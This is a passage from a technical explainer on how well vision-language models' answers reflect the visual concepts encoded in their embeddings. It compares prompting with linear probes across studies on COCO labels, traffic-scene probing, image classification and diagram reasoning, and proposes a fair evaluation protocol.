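| Indoor | Book, clock, vase, scissors, teddy bear, hair dryer, toothbrush | The clock on a church tower counts |
| Food | Banana, apple, sandwich, orange, broccoli, carrot, hot dog, pizza, doughnut, cake | A bowl of soup doesn't count |
| Furniture | Chair, couch, potted plant, bed, dining table, toilet | A bookcase doesn't count |

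The file also has entries for shelves, cabinets and other food, but they are in separate groups with names such as "furniture-stuff" and "food-stuff". For the table, we assume that the study used only the object groups, as the study's concept names suggest.

Other datasets use the same words in their ordinary sense. MIT CSAIL's *SUN database* sorts 908 scene categories under headings including "indoor" and "outdoor". Its outdoor scenes include forests, deserts and mountains, and its indoor ones include bakeries, bars and bank vaults. A model that answers "Yes" to "outdoor" for a photograph of a forest is right under this scheme but wrong under COCO's. The model cannot infer from the prompt which scheme applies. A trained separator avoids this problem because its positive examples for "outdoor" are patches of benches, hydrants and traffic lights.

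Suppose that 600 of 1,000 photographs show outdoor scenes and 100 contain an object from COCO's "outdoor" group, with 90 of those 100 taken outdoors. A model that perfectly recognizes outdoor scenes flags all 600, so its F1 against COCO's labels is 2 × 90 / (600 + 100), or 0.26. A separator that finds 80 of the 100 photographs containing those objects, with 20 false alarms, gets 0.80. If the same detections are scored against the ordinary meaning of "outdoor", the model gets 1.00, and the separator gets 0.26 if 90 of its 100 positives are outdoor scenes.

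This may explain part of the gap on COCO, but it's only a hypothesis because the study's tables of detection results report only averages over all the concepts. If the affected concepts have a share *w* of the total weight and defining them in the prompt would raise their F1 by *g*, the dataset's score would rise by *wg*. With *g* = 0.5, these concepts would need 28% of the weight to account for the whole 0.141 gap. The weights can be calculated from COCO's public labels, but estimating *g* would require running the prompt again with definitions.

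Pascal is a reason to doubt that group names are the main cause. Prompting trails by 14 points there too, although most of Pascal's 83 concepts are plain nouns such as "dog", "wheel" and "sky". A small part of the list is ambiguous in other ways. For example, "coach" could mean a bus, a railway carriage or a trainer, and "light" could mean a lamp or daylight. If definitions closed the gap on COCO but not on Pascal, the two equal gaps would have different causes.

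### How common the concept is

An F1 score is hard to interpret without the baseline of always answering "Yes", which has an F1 of 2*p* / (1 + *p*), where *p* is the concept's prevalence, the share of pictures that contain it.

If CLEVR's three colours and three shapes are equally common, each concept has a prevalence of one third, and the baseline is 0.50. The random-patch detectors with linear separators scored below this, at 0.475 for CLIP and 0.488 for Llama, which is evidence of no useful detection. Without the baseline, these scores would suggest a weak detector.

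The next table follows one invented detector that finds 90% of the pictures with a concept and wrongly flags 5% of those without it:

| Prevalence | F1, always "Yes" | F1, detector | Balanced accuracy, detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.925 |
| 20% | 0.33 | 0.86 | 0.925 |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.925 |
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.925 |

The detector's miss rate and false-alarm rate are the same in every row, but its F1 falls from 0.92 to 0.26 because the false alarms come from a growing number of pictures without the concept. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detector's accuracy on pictures with the concept and its accuracy on pictures without it. It doesn't depend on prevalence, and always answering "Yes" gives 0.5.

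Goldberg and colleagues weight their average F1 score by concept frequency, so common concepts count for more, and these also tend to have higher F1 scores to begin with. In a dataset with two concepts, one in 50% of pictures and the other in 5%, a detector that always answers "Yes" has a plain average F1 of 0.38 and a weighted average of 0.61. A fair report gives both averages and the constant-"Yes" score under each. If prompting did worse mainly on rare concepts, the gap between prompting and the embedding-based detectors would be wider in the plain average than in the weighted one.

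AUROC doesn't depend on prevalence, and it can help show whether the threshold is the problem. If a probe beats the prompted model in F1 but their AUROCs are equal, the lead may come entirely from the threshold, and calibrating the prompted model's cut-off on P(yes) may close it. If the probe also has a higher AUROC, it ranks the pictures better overall, and changing the cut-off won't close the gap at every level of recall.

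Neither measure can replace F1 for someone who needs to use the labels. In the last row of the table, the detector raises more than five false alarms for every correct detection, even though its balanced accuracy is 0.925. In the 1,000-image test, the stricter cut-off raised F1 by 16 points but lowered balanced accuracy from 0.90 to 0.89, because balanced accuracy gives recall on the 100 positives as much weight as performance on the 900 negatives. The choice of measure can determine which method wins, so experimenters have to make it before they see the results.

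### When a model supplies the labels

Having a model label pictures avoids the slow work of labelling them by hand. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) introduced Visual Concept Ranking (VCR) to find which visual features a model relies on when it classifies skin lesions as benign or malignant. They wanted to test tens of thousands of concepts, including the 20,000 most common English words, so human labelling was impractical.

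VCR takes its labels from OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. The label for each image and concept word is the cosine between their OpenCLIP vectors. VCR then gives the image to the model under study, asks it about the lesion, and records the embedding at the last position of the prompt. A linear regression predicts the label from this embedding, and its normalized weights become the concept vector. The regression penalizes large weights because the embeddings have thousands of entries and there are only hundreds of images. To measure a concept's importance, VCR computes how the log-probability of "malignant" changes as the embedding moves along the concept vector. It repeats the procedure on resampled images to test whether the average effect differs from zero.

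VCR isn't fully circular, because OpenCLIP is neither the model under study nor a generative model that answers questions. But a similar comparison would be circular if an experimenter asked Llama whether each training picture contains a dog, trained a separator on the replies, and tested the separator on more of Llama's replies. The prompted detector would then score 100%, because its own answers would be the labels. The separator's score would measure how well the embeddings predict Llama's answers, right or wrong.

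The separator's agreement with the teacher puts only loose limits on its accuracy. Suppose the teacher's labels are 90% correct and the separator matches them on 95% of the pictures. On the other 5%, exactly one of the two is right. The separator's accuracy can therefore be anywhere from 85%, if the teacher is right on all of those pictures, to 95%, if the separator is.

Training the separator on the model's answers, with no human labels, is useful when the test labels come from people. If the model's answers reflect the ordinary sense of "outdoor", the separator will learn that sense too. If the separator still matches the human labels better than the model's answers do, better knowledge of the dataset's conventions can't be the reason. One possible reason is that the model's mistakes are scattered and a simple linear boundary doesn't reproduce them all. The threshold would also have to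 be chosen using the model's answers, since tuning it on human labels would restore part of the separator's advantage.

Janizek and colleagues also compared VCR's scores with a measure that did not come from OpenCLIP. They fine-tuned OpenFlamingo-4B on artificial pictures, controlling how strongly features such as colour and shape correlated with the correct answer. Then they changed each feature and measured the effect on the model's output. Across 800 combinations of feature, correlation strength and resampled training set, VCR's scores had a correlation of 0.53 with the measured effects. The correlation was above 0.6 for six of the eight pairs of features. For the two pairs about position (left or right, and top or bottom), there was no significant positive correlation. The labels may be the cause if OpenCLIP's scores for words like "left" contain little information about position, but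 the experiment did not test this.

They also ran a test in which a feature went with one answer during fine-tuning and with the opposite answer in the pictures used for the analysis. VCR got the direction of the feature's effect right 92% of the time. A method that used only OpenCLIP's scores and the model's outputs, with no embeddings, got it right 18% of the time, because it picked up the correlation in the new pictures. VCR measures a feature's influence rather than its presence, so neither figure is a detection score. The two methods did about equally well (98% and 100%) on features with the same correlation in both sets. The difference between them appeared only when the correlation was reversed, so a comparison of prompts with probes also needs a test set with shifted correlations.

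### Which model to ask

Goldberg and colleagues prompted the same Llama model that produced the image embeddings. This is the right choice for testing readout, meaning how much of the information in a model's embeddings shows up in its answers. If a stronger model had answered the questions, the difference between the models could have caused either detector's lead.

For someone who wants to label a collection of photographs, the relevant comparison is instead between the best detectors of each kind. Llama 3.2 dates from 2024, and the study reports no image scores from prompting a newer model. A newer model's answers might well beat the separators trained on Llama's embeddings. That would change the practical advice, but not the finding that detectors trained on Llama's embeddings do better than Llama's own answers.

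SpecLook's results on POPE are a reason to expect improvement on plain objects, although POPE's balanced questions about single object classes are not comparable with the COCO test on which Llama scored 0.686. A better model may recognize more buses and bottles, but the question still won't specify that a church clock counts as "indoor".

The best available model may also offer no access to its embeddings. Janizek and colleagues wanted to explain a result from GPT-4o, which outsiders can use only through OpenAI's interface. VCR needs a model's internal values, so they looked for an open model that behaved similarly and chose OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct. Practical comparisons will often likewise compare a closed model's answers with an open model's embeddings. The result can show which to use, but it doesn't measure readout in either model.

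### A protocol that separates the effects

The main step is to give every detector the same number of labelled pictures for each concept and to charge every choice to that budget. Call the number *n*:

| Detector | Labels per concept | What the experimenter may set with them |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt, name only | 0 | Nothing |
| Zero-shot prompt with a definition | 0 | Nothing |
| Calibrated prompt | *n* | Wording and cut-off on P(yes) |
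| Few-shot prompt | *n* | Examples in the prompt and cut-off |
| Probe | *n* | Concept vector, layer and threshold |
| Probe on embeddings after the question | *n* | Concept vector, layer and threshold |

With *n* = 40, a probe might use 30 pictures to train the vector and 10 to choose the layer and threshold. The probe and the prompt must also get the same kind of label. An outline of a dog labels every patch in the picture, so a probe trained on 40 outlined pictures gets far more information than a prompt calibrated on 40 yes/no labels. The probe must learn from yes/no labels too, or the report must list outlines as a separate condition.

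The comparison needs more than one value of *n*. In earlier experiments on CLIP-type models, detectors trained on images needed anywhere from about four to several hundred labelled images per class to match detectors built from text. Running the comparison at 10, 50 and 250, for instance, would show where the probe overtakes the prompt and whether its lead keeps growing.

The experimenter should take the definitions from the dataset's documentation and write them before looking at any test errors. For "outdoor", the definition is the list of five objects. All later prompts should include the definition. The difference between the first two rows measures the effect of the names, and the difference between the second row and the calibrated prompt measures the effect of tuning the wording and cut-off. Any lead the probe keeps over the calibrated and few-shot prompts needs another explanation.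 The order in which the experimenter adds these changes matters because their effects may overlap. For example, a cut-off can hide some of the harm from a misleading name.

A comparison that uses few-shot prompts needs results for subgroups of pictures as well as an average. Janizek and colleagues describe an earlier finding that adding examples to GPT-4o's prompt improved its classification of lesions on darker skin and worsened it on lighter skin. An average over all patients could hide both changes. For COCO, the subgroups could be pictures with large objects and pictures with small ones.

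The experimenter can create the shifted test set by changing which things appear together. If most dogs in the training pictures are with people, the test should have many dogs alone and many people without dogs. A separator that partly responds to leashes and hands will lose accuracy, as will a model that guesses from context. The experimenter should measure each detector's F1 first with the threshold from the original data, then with one chosen on a few labelled pictures from the new set. If F1 recovers, the shift moved the scores up or down but left the pictures in roughly the right order.

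The comparison should report a confidence interval for the difference between two detectors on the same pictures. Suppose detector A labels 870 of 1,000 pictures correctly and detector B labels 850 correctly. If we treat the two results as independent, the 95% interval for A's lead of 2 points runs from about −1.0 to 5.0. But if we know that A alone was right on 30 pictures and B alone on 10, then both were right or both were wrong on the other 960, and the interval shrinks to between 0.8 and 3.2. For F1, a bootstrap of the difference also accounts for this pairing. Each draw should take whole pictures with the labels for all their concepts, because a picture with a fork probably has a plate as well. The experimenter should also repeat the comparison with several paraphrases and several draws of the *n* labelled pictures.

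A fair comparison also reports how much computation and labeling each method needs. On COCO, asking about each concept separately takes 145,000 runs, while a plain probe on the patches takes 5,000 runs of the vision encoder and none of the language model. Scoring a picture that fills all four of Llama's tiles then takes 6,400 × 29 dot products, or about 240 million multiplications, which is far less than the encoder's own computation. Eight examples in a few-shot prompt add eight pictures for the model to process, although the software can do this once per concept and reuse the result if the examples come first. Most of the work for the probe is labeling. At 250 labels per concept, 29 concepts need 7,250 yes/no decisions by a person, which makes sense for a fixed list of concepts and a million photographs but not for a single search for leather.

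## Following a concept from the vision encoder to the answer

Even a fair comparison between a probe and a model's answers measures only two points in the model. To find out where the answers fall behind, a researcher can train the same kind of probe after each layer of the vision encoder, after the projector, and after each layer of the language model. The researcher can then plot the probes' accuracy by depth and compare it with the accuracy of the answers.

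Suppose a model answers 60% of the questions about a concept correctly. If probes reach 95% in the encoder but only 60% at the end of the language model, the information was lost between those two points. If they still reach 95% at the end, the information arrived, but the model did not turn it into the right word. If no probe exceeds 60%, the encoder probably never represented the concept in a linear form.

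*Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared models' responses with probes at the encoder, the projection into the language model, and the language model's output. Theodoridis and colleagues trained probes at every layer of six small models, which gives results at many more points.

### Measuring the curve

Saving the hundreds or thousands of patch vectors that each image has at every layer would take too much storage for thousands of images and dozens of layers. Theodoridis and colleagues therefore averaged each layer's patch vectors into one vector and trained the probe on that. Averaging discards position. If some patches contain a signal for "lit blinker", the average contains the same amount of it whether the truck's left or right blinker is lit, so the probe can't tell the two apart.

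For concepts that involve left and right, they also trained probes on a second kind of vector, made by averaging the left and right parts of the image separately and joining the two results. They call a concept explicitly encoded if a probe succeeds on the plain average, and implicit in the layout of the patches if a probe succeeds only when the two sides stay separate. In the implicit case, a later layer would still have to compute the concept. In the language model, they also trained probes on the embedding of the last token in the prompt, because the model generates its reply from that embedding.

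A low probe score is more informative at the last layer than at any other. In earlier layers, a concept may be present in a form that later layers can make linear. After the last layer, only one linear step remains, from the last token's embedding to the vocabulary scores, so anything that isn't linear by then cannot affect the next word. The model's choice between "Yes" and "No" is therefore a linear classification of that embedding, and an ideal linear probe can't do worse. A real probe may do slightly worse because it learns from a limited number of images.

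Accuracies on questions with different numbers of answers need a common scale. If *a* is the probe's accuracy and *c* is the accuracy of guessing, the chance-corrected accuracy is

a′ = (a − c) / (1 − c), or zero if a is below c

An accuracy of 75% on a two-way question and one of 60% on a five-way question both become 50%.

A probe with thousands of weights can find patterns in a small dataset by luck, so guessing isn't always the right baseline. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) uses a stricter baseline for its probes of 14 frozen vision encoders. The researchers retrained each probe 1,000 times on shuffled answers and marked a result only if it exceeded 95% of the shuffled scores. When a result falls short of that threshold, they conclude only that probes on averaged features recover little.

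### Presence, count and distance

Theodoridis and colleagues made their images in CARLA, a driving simulator, which let them produce sets of images that differ in only one respect: whether a pedestrian or traffic barrel is present, how many of them there are (zero to four), whether a truck's left or right blinker is on, which side of the road a pedestrian walks along, or whether a pedestrian or bicycle faces left or right. The object is between 5 and 50 metres from the camera.

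For each class and distance, the probes had 400 images for training, 50 for validation and 50 for testing, and the test images came from a town not in the training set. A two-way test therefore has 100 images. Under the formula Theodoridis and colleagues used for their intervals, a perfect score on 100 images is compatible with a true accuracy of 96%, and a score of 60% is barely enough to rule out guessing.

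They chose models with fewer than four billion parameters because the computers in vehicles cannot run larger ones. Qwen3-VL-2B, InternVL3.5-2B and Ovis2.5-2B are general-purpose models. VST-3B is trained for spatial tasks, and they tested two versions of it. DriveFusionQA is trained for driving.

Probes for presence were no better than chance in the first layers of the encoder. By the middle to late layers, they were close to perfect for objects up to 20 metres away and stayed so to the end of the language model. They were less accurate at 30 to 50 metres, and this difference arose inside the encoder.

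The probes for distant objects then became more accurate in the middle layers of the language model. For pedestrians at 50 metres, the chance-corrected accuracy for Ovis2.5 rose by 32% between the first and last language-model layers. The language model receives only the vision encoder's output, so the improvement can't come from new visual information. Theodoridis and colleagues suggest that it comes from the question, which tells the language model what to look for.

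Averaging the patches may also account for some of this. At 30 metres, a pedestrian measures 49 by 92 pixels in a 1,920 by 1,080 image, or about 0.2% of its area, and a barrel measures 34 by 43, or 0.07%. A signal from so few patches is very weak in an average over the whole image. The maximum beat the mean in the SuperActivator study for this kind of reason. The last token's embedding doesn't have this problem, because attention can give a few patches most of the weight. A max-token detector on the encoder might therefore find distant pedestrians that the averaged probe misses. If so, the encoder loses less with distance than the curve suggests.

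Counting accuracy follows a similar pattern, but it is lower in the encoder and jumps more clearly later. For pedestrians at 10 metres in Ovis2.5, chance-corrected accuracy rose from 67.6% at layer 12 of the language model to about 87.8% at layer 16 (from 74% to 90% in plain accuracy). Probes were slightly more accurate for barrels than for pedestrians, probably because the barrels stood in a row while the pedestrians could overlap.

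*Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) also reports that visual information becomes more usable there. It tests the values that image tokens supply to the attention mechanism on two tasks, outlining objects and matching points between images. The best of these values compared well with strong vision encoders, but the comparison favours the language model because it uses the highest score among all heads and layers.

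### Left, right and facing direction

The truck's blinkers are the clearest example of a concept that first appears in the language model. On the plain average, the probes' chance-corrected accuracy stayed near zero throughout the encoder. When the truck was near, it rose from about 10% to 90% within one or two layers in the middle of the language model. The encoder did preserve the necessary layout, because probes that kept the left and right sides separate reached a chance-corrected accuracy at 5 metres of about 85% for Ovis2.5 and 73% for Qwen3-VL, though less for the other models. At 20 metres or more, the encoder retained too little information even for these probes, and the language model did not recover it.

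The pedestrian's side of the road was easier to detect. At short distances, probes that kept the sides separate were almost perfect in the encoder, and the plain average reached 76% in Ovis2.5 after correcting for chance. A pedestrian is much larger than a blinker, and probably much more common in the models' training data.

The jump in the language model did not occur for facing direction. At 5 metres, the middle layers of the encoder contained some information about which way a pedestrian faced, especially in Ovis2.5 and Qwen3-VL, but only in the layout of the patches. Probe accuracy then declined over the rest of the model. The bicycle's direction was clearer at short distances, perhaps because a bicycle is larger from the side, but at 20 metres or more probe accuracy approached chance.

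Theodoridis and colleagues conclude that the language model is the main bottleneck for facing direction at short distances, and that the encoder is the main bottleneck for everything at long distances. In InternVL3.5, the projector also lost much of the information about direction. Training for spatial tasks or driving barely changed any of these curves.

### Right in the embedding, wrong in the reply

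The researchers then asked the models about the same scenes. The prompt listed the possible answers and demanded a single word. For the comparison, they trained new probes on the last token alone, so that the probe and the reply would depend on the same embedding. The table gives accuracies in percent for two of the models at 5 metres, or 10 metres for the side of the road:

| Concept | Qwen3-VL, encoder probe | Qwen3-VL, last-layer probe | Qwen3-VL, answer | InternVL3.5, encoder probe | InternVL3.5, last-layer probe | InternVL3.5, answer |
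|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian present | 99.8 | 95.7 | 94.0 | 98.1 | 94.8 | 87.0 |
| Barrel present | 96.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.8 | 99.6 | 82.0 |
| Number of pedestrians | 74.4 | 88.2 | 78.3 | 61.3 | 84.6 | 75.8 |
| Number of barrels | 87.0 | 97.6 | 88.0 | 73.8 | 96.1 | 74.2 |
| Which blinker is on | 52.8 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 53.9 | 99.9 | 50.0 |
| Side of the road | 73.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 72.6 | 97.9 | 98.0 |
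| Pedestrian's direction | 58.0 | 60.5 | 45.0 | 56.2 | 63.0 | 53.0 |
| Bicycle's direction | 80.1 | 75.0 | 40.0 | 70.1 | 79.0 | 50.0 |

On the blinkers, the two models have nearly identical probe scores at both points, but Qwen3-VL answers every question correctly while InternVL3.5 does no better than guessing. InternVL3.5's result is the clearest case of what Theodoridis and colleagues call cognitive failure, in which the last layer encodes the information but the answer is wrong. Counting barrels is a milder case in both models. The pedestrian's direction is an example of their other kind, perceptual failure, since both the answers and the last-layer probes are close to chance.

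The name "perceptual failure" can mislead because its definition refers to the last layer, not the encoder. The pedestrian's direction qualifies, even though the encoder contains some of the information at 5 metres and later layers fail to carry it forward. Theodoridis and colleagues suggest improving the encoder to address perceptual failures in general, but that may do little for this one.

A model that always gives the same answer scores exactly 50% on a balanced two-way test. If InternVL3.5 leans towards "Left" regardless of the picture, a different cut-off between the scores for "Left" and "Right" might correct it. Theodoridis and colleagues did not test this directly, but they trained a sparse classifier, limited to a handful of tokens, on the model's roughly 150,000 vocabulary scores. If a cut-off between "Left" and "Right" were enough, the classifier could have found it. For InternVL3.5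 on the blinkers, the classifier improved only slightly on the model's answers, using unrelated tokens. This is weak evidence against a simple bias, because the classifier had only 24 images per class across all distances, including those where the encoder retains too little information.

In other cases, the classifier nearly closed the gap by using words or fragments closely related to the answer. These included several variants of "none" for VST on the presence of a pedestrian, and fragments such as "tw" for Ovis2.5 on two pedestrians. This fits a known problem called surface form competition, in which several spellings or synonyms split the probability that should go to one answer. Results got worse overall when the researchers scored only the listed answers, which might avoid this problem, but they had also removed the list from the prompt.

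The two versions of VST suggest that training can narrow such a gap. The second version had an extra stage of reinforcement learning. On the blinkers, its last-layer probe was only slightly more accurate than the first version's (99.7% against 98.1%), but the accuracy of its answers rose from 58% to 81%. The same training did not help with bicycles, where the second version's answers were 38% accurate, while the probe reached 87%.

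All of these images are artificial. As a check, Theodoridis and colleagues applied the 5-metre probes, without retraining, to real street photographs. Accuracy was 82% to 98% for whether a pedestrian was present (168 photographs) and 62% to 90% for the count (52 photographs). They did not run this check for blinkers or direction.

They also moved the models' embeddings along the probes' directions while the models described a scene. Descriptions that had mentioned a pedestrian or barrel described an empty road instead in nearly every case, and the rest of the description remained accurate. For counts, the success rate ranged from 43% to 98%, except for DriveFusionQA, where it was 3 out of 38. Such tests may not show that a model normally uses the direction.

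*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) had already attributed failures on six tasks that depend more on vision than on knowledge to the language model. In one task, the model is given a reference point in one picture and must choose the matching point in another from four options. Models often scored at chance even though their encoders had suitable representations, and their choices resembled those of a baseline without the image.

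Fu and colleagues tested three explanations. Probes at every layer were about as accurate as the vision model alone, so the information did not degrade much on the way. Tuning the prompt by adding trained vectors in front of it helped only a little. Tuning the language model helped most, and also did the most to reduce the bias towards certain options and direct attention to the image. They conclude that the bottleneck is the language model's ability to interpret visual representations.

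*Seeing but Not Believing* reports that the deeper layers of several model families attend to the relevant part of the image even when the answer is wrong. Attention maps are weaker evidence than a probe, because a model can attend to the right region without extracting the right property from it.

### Object names and training data

Two years before the traffic study, Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024) found a much larger gap on a more familiar task. For *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?*, they asked ten models what kind of object a photograph showed and counted an answer as correct if it contained the dataset's label. On ImageNet, the best model was GPT-4, which reached 60.6% with the list of 1,000 class names in its prompt. CLIP reached 74.8% by matching the same pictures to phrases. LLaVA-1.5-7B, which uses the same CLIP encoder, reached 22.8% without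 the list, which was too long for its prompt.

To find the cause, the researchers tested the model's wording, its internal information and its training in turn. The table shows their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B in percent. The "forced choice" is the class name with the highest probability, after a correction for how likely each name is without the image:

| Dataset | Free answer | Forced choice | Probe on last layer | Linear classifier on CLIP encoder | Answer after training the projector |
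|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 22.8 | 47.6 | 77.1 | 85.2 | 85.7 |
| Flowers102 | 5.9 | 26.8 | 96.2 | 98.6 | 97.6 |
| StanfordCars | 0.0 | 48.8 | 82.8 | 91.5 | 90.4 |
| Caltech101 | 47.1 | 85.6 | 97.3 | 97.6 | 97.5 |

Part of the model's problem is producing the label. On StanfordCars, its free answers never contained the exact name, but when forced to choose from the 196 class names, it picked the right one nearly half the time. Rewording the question changed the ImageNet score by only about three points.

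The probes on the last layer show that most of the information is still there. Zhang and colleagues describe it as largely preserved, which is fair for flowers and everyday objects, but on ImageNet and StanfordCars a linear classifier is eight or nine percentage points less accurate at the end of the language model than on the encoder. For cars, the error rate doubles from 8.5% to 17.2%.

The probe and the classifier on the encoder learned from the datasets' labels, which put the free answers at a disadvantage. The most useful result is in the last column, where Zhang and colleagues trained LLaVA on the same labels, written as text, and changed only the projector. The gap disappeared, and on ImageNet the trained model answered as accurately as the classifier on its encoder. The language model's weights did not change, so it could already produce the right names when the projector supplied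 image vectors in a suitable form.

The original LLaVA model's accuracy on a class depended heavily on how often the class name occurred in its training data. It answered 82.7% correctly for ImageNet classes whose names occurred more than 10,000 times, and 3.0% for those whose names occurred fewer than ten times. CLIP's accuracy on the same classes was unrelated to how often the names occurred in LLaVA's training data, and the relation disappeared in LLaVA after it was trained on ImageNet. The form of the data mattered much less. Training on captions that mentioned the class name raised accuracy on flowers to 92.0%, and training on questions and answers raised it to 97.6%.

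Getting better at naming objects also helped the model answer other questions about them. Zhang and colleagues built a test of 2,000 multiple-choice questions that GPT-4 generated from Wikipedia pages about the ImageNet classes. To answer one, such as where the animal in the picture comes from, a model has to recognize an object that the question does not name. Training on ImageNet together with LLaVA's original data raised the score from 38.0% to 49.8%. Training on ImageNet alone lowered it from 38.0% to 30.6%, so the model had lost other abilities.

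The size of this gap does not carry over to concept detection, because a question such as "Is there a guinea pig in the image?" already supplies the name. When Zhang and colleagues gave LLaVA only two class names to choose from, it trailed CLIP on ImageNet by 6 points, compared with 46 points with 100 names. But CLIP made so few errors on the easier task that LLaVA still made about 24 times as many. The cause of the gap may still apply to concept detection, since a model trained on few pictures paired with the word "laminate" or "wicker" may have trouble linking the word to what its encoder detects.

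Another 2024 study, *Vision language models are blind*, tested models on simple shapes, using tasks that require almost no knowledge, such as finding the circled letter in a word and counting overlapping circles. It also attributed the models' errors to the language model's failure to decode what the encoder had captured.

### Arrows in diagrams

Names and training data are less likely to explain failures on diagrams, where every colour and shape is common. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) used artificial diagrams of five labelled nodes joined by arrows and tested eleven properties. Qwen3-VL-8B correctly identified the colour of a node in 95.5% of cases and whether an arrow was solid or dashed in 85.7%. It scored only 53.9% on the direction of an arrow and 55.9% on whether a path leads from one node to another through a third. Guessing would score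 50% on both of these.

The probes in this study classify a single patch or word, not an average. In early trials, some probes were 100% accurate for a trivial reason. A probe asked for the colour of node A could output the colour of whatever patch it received. Yoshida and colleagues fixed this by adding diagrams without a node A, for which the right output was "not applicable", so that the probe had to identify the node as well as its colour. They trained the probes on random layouts and tested them on fixed layouts.

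Information about a node was in the patches around it, while information about the number of nodes or arrows was spread across almost the whole image, including the blank background. Both kinds of information became clearer in deeper encoder layers and passed through the projector almost unchanged. Single patches in the encoder contained little information about whether an arrow existed or which way it pointed. Accuracy on these rose sharply only in the language model, at the words of the question that named the two nodes. This resembles the jump for the truck's blinkers, in that the relation becomes linearly decodable once the question has specified what to relate.

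Yoshida and colleagues conclude that the signals for arrow direction and for paths are present although the model's answers fail, but their evidence is uneven. They count a probe as successful if it beats guessing by any margin, and they score each layer by its best position on the test data. With 200 test images and 256 independent patches, the best patch would reach about 60% accuracy even if every probe only guessed between two answers. For paths, probe accuracy was only slightly above the threshold, and so was the accuracy of the model's own answers. In an appendix, the researchers list arrow direction, arrow existence and paths among the properties that linear probes capture poorly. The model may still receive information about direction without using it, but the evidence is much weaker than for the blinkers in InternVL3.5.

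They also replaced the patches where probes were most accurate with an uninformative average vector, and compared the drop in correct answers with the drop from replacing random patches. For the shape of a node, the drop was 52 points larger at the start of the language model, about 10 points larger halfway through and no larger at layer 35, just before the end. For the colour of an arrow, the differences at the same stages were 29, 31 and 0 points. By layer 35, the information needed for the answer had evidently moved from the image tokens to the words.

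Flowcharts gave much the same picture. On arrow direction and paths, Qwen3-VL-8B answered exactly at chance, while probes for every property beat the threshold.

### Answers that beat the encoder

So far, the probe has nearly always done at least as well as the model. *Beyond the Linear Separability Ceiling* (Vompa, Tammet and Vaishnav, 2025) looks for exceptions using visual puzzles. In each puzzle, six pictures follow a rule, such as showing a person jumping on a motorcycle, and six do not. The model has to decide whether a thirteenth picture follows the rule.

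Their comparison classifier averages the encoder's patch vectors for each picture, then averages the six positive pictures and the six negative ones, and assigns the new picture to the closer average. The researchers call its accuracy the linear separability ceiling, although another linear classifier could do better. Its advantage over most probes is that it learns from the same twelve pictures that the model has in its prompt, so neither the classifier nor the model has extra labels.

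Most models' answers did not clearly beat this simple classifier. The table shows three of the larger models on one of the two puzzle sets, in percent, with 95% intervals of at most ±3.8. The answers come after step-by-step reasoning:

| Model | Classifier on encoder | Classifier on final image tokens | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral 12B | 76.0 | 88.0 | 84.2 |
| Gemma3 27B | 88.6 | 50.0 | 87.2 |
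| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 86.8 | 74.8 | 93.2 |

Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL did better than the classifier on their encoders. The language model made the image tokens easier to separate in Pixtral but harder to separate in Qwen2.5-VL. In Gemma3, the final image tokens were useless, although the answers were mostly right. Vompa and colleagues take this as evidence of non-linear reasoning on top of the embeddings.

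Gemma3's final image tokens may score 50% simply because the model has finished using them. In a model of this design, the reply comes from the last token, and the image tokens at the final layer do not affect it. The replacement experiment on diagrams also suggests that the relevant information has moved to the text tokens before then. A probe on the last token, like the one in the traffic study, would be the appropriate test.

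Vompa and colleagues then trained smaller models to see what would raise their answers above the ceiling. One method added trainable vectors after the rest of the prompt. Each token in such a model receives information only from earlier tokens, so these vectors cannot change the image tokens. The vectors still improved the answers, which is good evidence that the images' representations had not been the limit. They were enough for puzzles about the meaning of a scene, but puzzles about complex relations required changes to the model's main weights.

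Training the projector had worked well for naming objects, but here, in tests on the Phi model, the gains did not transfer to a new arrangement of the prompt. Zhang and colleagues had tested on the same form of question that they trained on, so their result does not show whether their gains would have held after a similar change. Vompa and colleagues also tried rewarding the model for separating the final embeddings more clearly. On complex relations, the trained model failed on new prompt formats even though the embeddings remained well separated.

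### Where each kind of concept gets stuck

The studies use different models, images and probes, so their numbers aren't directly comparable, but the concepts differ in broadly consistent ways:

| Concept | In the encoder | Near the end of the language model | In the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby object present | Clear | Clear | 82–100% correct |
| Distant object present | Weaker, at least in an average | Improved, but weaker than for near objects | Not compared here |
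| Kind of object | Clear | Mostly preserved | Poor for names that are rare in training |
| Small counts | Partly encoded | Better than in the encoder | Mostly below the probe |
| Which blinker is on, nearby | Only in the layout of patches | Clear | Perfect in some models, chance in others |
| Direction of a nearby bicycle | Partly encoded | Partly encoded | At or below chance |
| Direction of a nearby pedestrian | Weak, and only in the layout | Weak | About chance |
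| Direction of an arrow | Barely visible in single patches | Clearer at the words that name the nodes | About chance |

Small or distant objects are the best evidence that the encoder loses information, subject to the doubt about averaging. The pedestrian's direction is the best example of information that is lost on the way. Kinds of object and the blinkers are the best examples of information that arrives but isn't used, and a remedy has been demonstrated for kinds of object.

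Detecting concepts in datasets such as COCO or OpenSurfaces mostly means identifying which objects and materials are present and what kind they are. This information usually reaches the end of the language model, so if the answers fall short, the problem is more likely to arise late in the model than early. For Llama 3.2 Vision, this is only an expectation, because none of these studies followed a concept through a model that takes in the image through cross-attention.

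### What the SuperActivator comparison measured in Llama

Goldberg and colleagues compared Llama's answers with detectors built on its image embeddings, so how to interpret the gap between them depends on where those embeddings came from. They almost certainly came from the vision encoder, because Llama's language model has no patch vectors. This would also explain why the study lists the depths for Llama's image embeddings separately from those for its text embeddings, and why it uses a CLS token for images, which only the encoder has. The projector outputs patch vectors too, but it is a single step and could not supply nine different depths.

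The study therefore measured only the encoder and the final answer. The separators' 14-point lead on COCO shows that Llama's encoder contains information about the concepts that the answers do not reflect, though some of the lead may come from the separators learning the dataset's labels. The lead cannot show whether the language model never took up that information, lost it in a later layer, or still had it at the last token and output the wrong word anyway.

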